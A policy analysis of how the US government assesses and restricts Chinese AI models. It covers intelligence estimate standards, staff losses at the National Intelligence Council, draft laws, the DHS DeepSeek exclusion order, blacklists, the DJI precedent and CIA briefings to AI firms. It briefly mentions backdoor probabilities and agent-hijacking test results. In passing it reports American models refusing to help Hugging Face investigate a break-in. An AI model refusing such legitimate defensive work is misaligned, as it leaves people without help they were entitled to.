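| "does not cover" | Keeps readers from treating the judgement as a general clearance |
| "One agency" | Puts the dissent and its reason beside the majority view |
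| "We would raise our estimate if" | Commits the analysts to an indicator |

The right term depends on how many models a judgement covers. In the invented example of a clean test, a model that passed still had about a 3% chance of containing a backdoor, which is "almost no chance". If five such models had independent chances, the probability that at least one contained a backdoor would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, which is "very unlikely". For 20 models it would be about 46%, a "roughly even chance". If one order from Beijing could affect every company, the chances would not be independent and these combined probabilities would be lower.

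Stating a likelihood is useful even when confidence is low, because readers will otherwise supply their own. An analyst might object that such a likelihood is little better than a guess, but someone who reads only that the agencies "cannot rule out" a backdoor could take that to mean a 1% chance or a 50% one.

### The NIC since 2025

An estimate also needs experienced people willing to write an unwelcome judgement, and the NIC has lost many of its senior staff. The losses followed a February 2025 memo for the White House, in which the NIC judged it unlikely that Venezuela's government was coordinating with the gang Tren de Aragua. This undercut the administration's argument for using the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, to deport alleged members.

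According to Just Security, emails later showed that Gabbard's chief of staff had told NIC leaders to revise the text so that nobody could use it "against the DNI or POTUS". The April version had softer wording but the same conclusion. In May Gabbard removed the council's leaders. In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, an essay highly critical of the administration, Curlee and Feinberg (2026) write that the acting chair lost his job after refusing to rethink the assessment.

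The administration says the agencies were already politicized and that Gabbard was correcting this. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on her August 2025 reorganization says she removed the NIC's former leaders for leaking classified information to reporters, but gives no evidence. The emails are good evidence that her office wanted changes for political reasons, but they don't prove why she dismissed anyone.

In the reorganization, Gabbard moved core work on foreign influence, cyber threats and weapons proliferation from separate centers into the NIC and the office that oversees it. She said this would remove duplication, and it could help an estimate on Chinese AI by bringing the relevant specialists together. But such an estimate also needs forecasting and outside expertise, and she closed the NIC's long-range forecasting group and a council of outside advisers, which she accused of promoting partisan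 priorities.

Gabbard resigned in May 2026, and Bill Pulte, who had no national security experience, became acting director. Curlee and Feinberg report that he fired the official who oversaw the NIC and dismissed at least 21 of its career staff, "all but liquidating" it. The damage may be smaller than they describe. Griffin writes in *Estimating the estimators* that several senior staff left, but that the New York Times doubted how far Pulte had carried out his wider cuts at ODNI. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director in late July.

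The NIC has produced unwelcome work since the 2025 dismissals. Griffin cites a report, revealed in March 2026, that concluded even a large American attack would be unlikely to remove Iran's rulers. Officials could press for an alarming estimate of Chinese AI if they want to ban Chinese models, or for a mild one if they want a trade deal.

The remaining staff may also have more to do. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026) directs the NIC to assess proliferation risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced AI technology. If the NIC had to write a separate report for every license, it might have little time for an estimate. The CIA and other agencies could lend drafters, but the NIC would still need senior people to settle disagreements between them.

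### Putting the standards into law

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would write most of Directive 203 into law. The committee approved the bill in May by 14 votes to 3. Two of the three opponents said they objected to how the committee had handled certain classified activities, and neither mentioned the analytic standards.

Section 603 would forbid analysts to shape an assessment to suit a policy. It would also require most assessments to include a section on sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and changes from earlier judgements, though those under 300 words or for the President's daily briefing would be exempt. Each agency would have to measure how well it follows the standards and report the results to Congress.

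The requirement would make it harder for a future director to drop the standards quietly. But section 603 refers to the directive for the likelihood terms, so a director could still change the percentages. The section also omits the rule against putting confidence and likelihood in one sentence and the instruction not to avoid difficult judgements.

Enforcement is a bigger gap. Directive 203 already banned political influence when Gabbard's chief of staff asked for the Venezuela memo to be rewritten. Complaints go to an ombuds who reports to the deputy director overseeing the NIC. Section 603 would not change that, nor would it protect an analyst who refuses to alter a judgement. Senator Ron Wyden proposed a separate amendment on whistleblowers, but the committee rejected it by nine votes to eight.

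## Using an assessment in policy

No legal route for restricting Chinese AI requires a National Intelligence Estimate. The US government ordered DeepSeek's products removed from most federal systems without a public one. An estimate could still improve such decisions, because each route depends on a different finding, and evidence that justifies one restriction may not justify another.

### What each route requires

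| Route | Who decides | Finding required | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on government use, by law | Congress | None in particular, within constitutional limits | The agencies Congress names |
| Supply-chain exclusion order | Homeland Security, the Pentagon or the DNI, on the advice of an interagency council | A supply-chain risk, with an explanation of why milder measures would not do | Federal agencies and their suppliers |
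| Commerce Department technology rules | Commerce | An undue or unacceptable risk from technology linked to a foreign adversary | Private companies and individuals as well |
| Entity List | A committee led by Commerce | Specific facts suggesting that a company acts, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests | Anyone who exports controlled technology to the company |
| List of Chinese military companies | The Pentagon | The company has ties to China's military or defense industry and operates in the United States | Mainly the Pentagon and its contractors |

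CAISI's finding that DeepSeek-based agents are easy to hijack is a good reason to keep them off government computers. It is much less relevant to Entity List decisions, which depend on a company's conduct. A military cyber unit's reported visits to Z.ai's offices could help justify listing Z.ai, but they do not show that a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 is unsafe to run.

### Bans already in force

The defense law for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, contains two bans. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, from the hedge fund behind it, or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for purposes such as research, evaluation and counterterrorism. Section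 6604 is much narrower and requires the DNI to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek and its successors from intelligence systems.

On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued an exclusion order to civilian agencies under a 2018 supply-chain law, and published it on 20 October. The agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, including other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). To keep a product, an agency has to give CISA a "compelling justification".

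The department's evidence is mostly about the hosted service. The department cited DeepSeek's servers in China, the Chinese state's legal powers and the app's collection of personal data, and its sources included DeepSeek's privacy policy and NowSecure's study of the iPhone app. These are reasonable grounds for barring officials from using the app. But the order also covers an American contractor's product that runs R1 on the contractor's own server, which sends DeepSeek nothing. In Bot Mutiny's account, the only stated risk that clearly applies to such a copy is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is true of almost any software. CAISI's hijacking results would be much better evidence. A milder order could have banned the app and allowed isolated copies that had passed a security test.

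Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception. Counting from 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. Agencies presumably received the order directly, but a small supplier might have learned about the ban too late to ask its government customer to apply for an exception.

The bans differ by agency. A civilian agency can still run Qwen or Kimi, but the Pentagon needs a waiver to do so. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, wants to close this gap with his No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems. Congress had not passed it as of his October statement (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

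None of this stops a private company or individual from using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports. The Commerce Department's technology rules could prevent such use. In 2024 the department used them to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, but it does not appear to have used them against a Chinese AI model.

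An open-weight model would be harder to restrict than antivirus software, because there may be no sale to prohibit. The emergency-powers law behind the rules also exempts "informational materials", and that exemption helped TikTok and its users block an earlier ban in court in 2020. Someone who downloads Qwen could argue that published weights are informational material. If the courts agreed, Commerce could still restrict a hosted service or a paid product, but Congress would probably have to pass a new law to restrict the weights themselves.

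### The two blacklists

Officials have been cautious about adding AI developers to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a June report based on unnamed sources, said the government had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms that it considered security risks. The same month, *Red Lines* said that no Chinese AI developer had faced US sanctions of any kind since 2024. This overlooks Z.ai, which Commerce added to the Entity List in January 2025, unless "sanctions" excludes that list.

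The Pentagon's list has been less predictable. On 13 February 2026 it posted a version that named Alibaba and Baidu and withdrew it about an hour later without giving a specific reason, according to Marine Link's *US removes updated list of companies allegedly assisting China's military* (2026). The withdrawn version had also dropped China's two largest memory-chip makers, which angered some critics of China. For a company checking whether a supplier is listed, the Pentagon's formal notice of 10 June, the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), is a better source than news stories from February.

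These lists would matter more under the intelligence bill for fiscal 2027. Section 612 would extend the intelligence agencies' ban on DeepSeek to any product or service from a Chinese company on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list or a Treasury Department list of companies in which Americans may not invest. It would also make all intelligence agencies follow a limit on buying Chinese technology that now applies only to the FBI. Section 711 would prohibit certain AI models on intelligence systems. The Senate Intelligence Committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 20 May 2026, and these provisions will take effect only if Congress enacts them.

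Linking the ban to lists would save the agencies from judging each product, but the lists were designed for other purposes. Section 612 would ban Z.ai's models however well they resisted attack, but it would not cover an insecure model from an unlisted start-up. If the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list and later removed it, intelligence agencies would lose access to Qwen and then regain it, even if the model had not changed.

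### DJI and the deadline with a default

Congress has also tried to turn an assessment into action by deciding in advance what happens if nobody completes it. In December 2024 it gave the national security agencies a year to determine whether equipment from DJI and Autel posed an unacceptable risk. Both are Chinese drone makers, and DJI dominates the market for small drones. If no agency made a determination in time, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have to put both companies' equipment on its Covered List. New devices on that list cannot get the FCC approval they need to be sold in the United States.

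DJI spent much of 2025 asking the agencies to begin their review, because having no review would hurt it as much as a bad result. On 21 December, two days before the deadline, a group of agencies convened by the White House determined that drones and critical drone components made in any foreign country posed an unacceptable risk. The FCC added them to its Covered List the next day, along with the DJI and Autel equipment that Congress had named. DJI complained that the government had not released the information behind the decision. The government also published no review of DJI's products that the company or its customers could check.

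The FCC (2026) says that Congress or a national security agency determines that equipment poses an unacceptable risk, and the commission acts on that determination rather than assessing the danger itself. It has since proposed banning the import and marketing of some equipment it approved before listing, but only equipment listed in 2024 or earlier, which excludes DJI's drones. People can keep flying the DJI drones they own. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, House chairmen Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino wrote in their November 2026 report that DJI had become "a staple across American industries" before the government acted.

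The DJI case suggests that a default forces a decision but does little to prompt an investigation. H.R. 6909, the bill that would order an estimate on Chinese AI, sets a 180-day deadline but no consequence for missing it, so a Director who found the subject inconvenient could delay the estimate. With a default like DJI's, delay would no longer protect the companies. But officials who wanted a ban could get one by doing nothing, and they would have little reason to look for evidence that might weaken their case.

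A milder default would fit AI better. Congress could require that, if the estimate was late, the Director publish an unclassified summary of the agencies' conclusions so far and CAISI release its latest test results. It could also temporarily exclude Chinese models from a few sensitive systems, ending the exclusion after six months unless an agency justified renewing it. A year would also be too long to wait for a judgement about a particular model, since Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 in about two months.

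### What the House and CNAS propose

The House chairmen grouped their recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, finding out which models are running, sharing threat information, penalizing companies that illicitly extract American models' capabilities, and setting lasting rules with allies. The recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, Smalley reported.

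The order in which Congress carried out these measures would matter a lot. A contractor whose programmers use a renamed derivative of Kimi may not know that it is Chinese. If Congress imposed the ban before companies had inventories of their models, contractors would have to certify that they complied without being able to check, and the careless ones would do so anyway. The inventories would be useful even if the models turned out to be less dangerous than the chairmen think.

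*Red Lines*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published in June 2026, mainly calls for faster and more regular assessment. CNAS wants classified testing and a security assessment within 72 hours of each release. It also wants the Commerce Department to report on China's AI industry twice a year and write testing guidance for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. CISA would issue warnings about Chinese models, and the State Department would meet allies monthly to share information.

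In June, *Red Lines* counted only three published assessments of Chinese models. It said all three appeared weeks or months after the model's release and after the specialists had finished their technical work. If that is right, the main cause of delay was getting permission to publish, and a deadline could help a lot. Publication has become faster since then. CAISI and Britain's AISI published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its release, although CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 took about five weeks.

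The 72-hour deadline is hard to apply because developers no longer always publish the weights on the first day. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, during which CAISI could have tested only the hosted service. It would make more sense for CAISI to publish a short note within 72 hours of the hosted service's launch and another within 72 hours of the weights' release. Commerce would also need a rule for choosing which models to assess, since developers constantly upload new derivatives of Qwen.

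### Briefing American AI companies

An assessment can also lead to action without any new restriction if agencies share it with people who can use it. The CIA has a new unit that does this by briefing American AI companies, according to a December 2026 Washington Post report. Officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company, but the Post could not confirm which of them take part or how detailed the material is, according to Stan. The briefings reportedly cover China's progress and the American technologies Chinese spies are seeking.

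American governments long avoided spying to help particular companies because they thought intelligence agencies should protect national security, and giving stolen secrets to chosen firms would distort the market. President Obama put the rule in writing in 2014. President Biden repeated it in a 2022 order on electronic surveillance, which states that collecting trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage is "not a legitimate objective", as quoted in TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). The CIA declined to explain how its briefings of those companies fit with that order.

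Whether they break the rule depends on details that are still secret. Telling Anthropic that Chinese spies want its model weights is an ordinary security warning, like those the FBI and other agencies often give. Telling it that a Chinese laboratory has abandoned a training method after months of failure could save Anthropic a lot of money, which looks much more like a competitive advantage. Because the order's wording concerns the purpose of collection, the CIA could argue that it collected the information for the President and only later decided to share it. That argument would be hard to sustain if the companies began suggesting what the CIA should collect.

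The CIA set a precedent during the Cold War when it stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to American defense contractors, who used them to design better aircraft and missiles. But the government was those contractors' main customer and wanted the weapons for its own forces. OpenAI and Google sell mostly to the public, in competition with American firms that may not be getting the briefings.

China's Foreign Ministry said it was "gravely concerned". Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused American intelligence agencies of treating competition as a security issue and stealing other countries' trade secrets, Stan reported. The accusation of theft goes further than the published account, which does not describe how the CIA obtained the material. American officials have long accused China of stealing technology for its own companies, from fighter-jet data to genetically modified corn seeds. If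 that is true, Beijing's complaint is hypocritical, but the older American rule never depended on China's good behavior.

Section 701 of the Senate's intelligence bill contains a more limited version of this idea, a three-year trial in which the NSA would share threat intelligence with AI developers. Developers could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity that exploits access to American AI systems, and the NSA could not choose participants in a way that gave one an advantage over another. Under these limits, the NSA could warn developers about distillation, but they could not use a briefing to plan research. Only companies that already serve the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies could take part, which would exclude start-ups with no government contracts.

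Sharing also creates a problem for the drafters of an estimate, because the same companies supply much of the evidence about distillation. Suppose Anthropic tells the government that it suspects a Chinese laboratory of copying Claude, and CIA briefers later repeat the suspicion to OpenAI without naming the source. If OpenAI then reported it to another agency, that agency would seem to have a second source. To avoid this, the briefers would have to record where each claim began.

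### Objections to restriction

Restrictions would cost American users money. The House Select Committee on China acknowledged this by asking whether American companies are being forced to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Defenders of the existing bans can reply that the government is a small part of the market and can afford to pay more for security. That argument is convincing for the Pentagon but would be much less convincing for a ban on private use, at least until American open-weight models match the Chinese ones in quality and price. Anyone proposing such a ban should estimate what it would cost a hospital or a small software company, and compare that with the cost of keeping the model and limiting what it can access.

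A ban could also deprive defenders and researchers of useful tools. Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in when American models refused to help. The Homeland Security order may also interfere with the government's own testing. CAISI, which is part of a civilian department, downloads DeepSeek's models to examine them, and a literal reading of the order could require it to get an exception. Congress handled this better in the Pentagon's ban by providing for research and evaluation waivers. Future bans should automatically exempt isolated testing, because the government has no good way to tell whether a ban is still justified if it can't examine the model.

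Some critics suspect that security is a pretext for protecting American companies. Their suspicion is reasonable, since OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers if Chinese models disappeared. A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A department that did both would have a motive to find fault with Chinese models.

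But a commercial motive does not make a security finding false. The best reply is to write rules that apply to every model, regardless of its country of origin. The government could deny any agent access to patient records if attackers hijack it too often in a standard test, and it could keep sensitive data off any service if a foreign adversary can compel its operator to hand the data over. DeepSeek's app would fail the data rule. A self-hosted model, Chinese or American, would pass or fail the hijacking rule on its test results.

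Secret evidence is harder to defend against. Z.ai cannot easily rebut a claim about military visitors if it does not know the dates or the names. A company can challenge a supply-chain order in a federal appeals court, but the government may show classified evidence to the judges alone. The agencies have a serious reason for keeping such evidence secret, since revealing how they learned about a meeting could expose the person who told them.

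Open court challenges do catch mistakes, though. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi sued over its place on an earlier Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon's case rested largely on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. A judge found this evidence inadequate and blocked the restrictions, and the Pentagon took Xiaomi off the list. Where evidence must stay secret, the government could at least publish a summary detailed enough for the company to answer, and let lawyers with security clearances argue the company's side.

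Officials also tend to describe the evidence more strongly than the people who gathered it. Homeland Security wrote that using DeepSeek's apps "may result in the transfer of sensitive data" to China. In his statement praising the order, Moolenaar called DeepSeek a tool for the Chinese Communist Party "to spy, steal, and subvert export controls". He was citing his committee's own investigation as well as the order, but a school district that read only his statement would think the government had announced a proven case of spying. Agencies could reduce this confusion by publishing the full technical findings before any politician comments on them, with the likelihood and confidence of each judgement on the first page.
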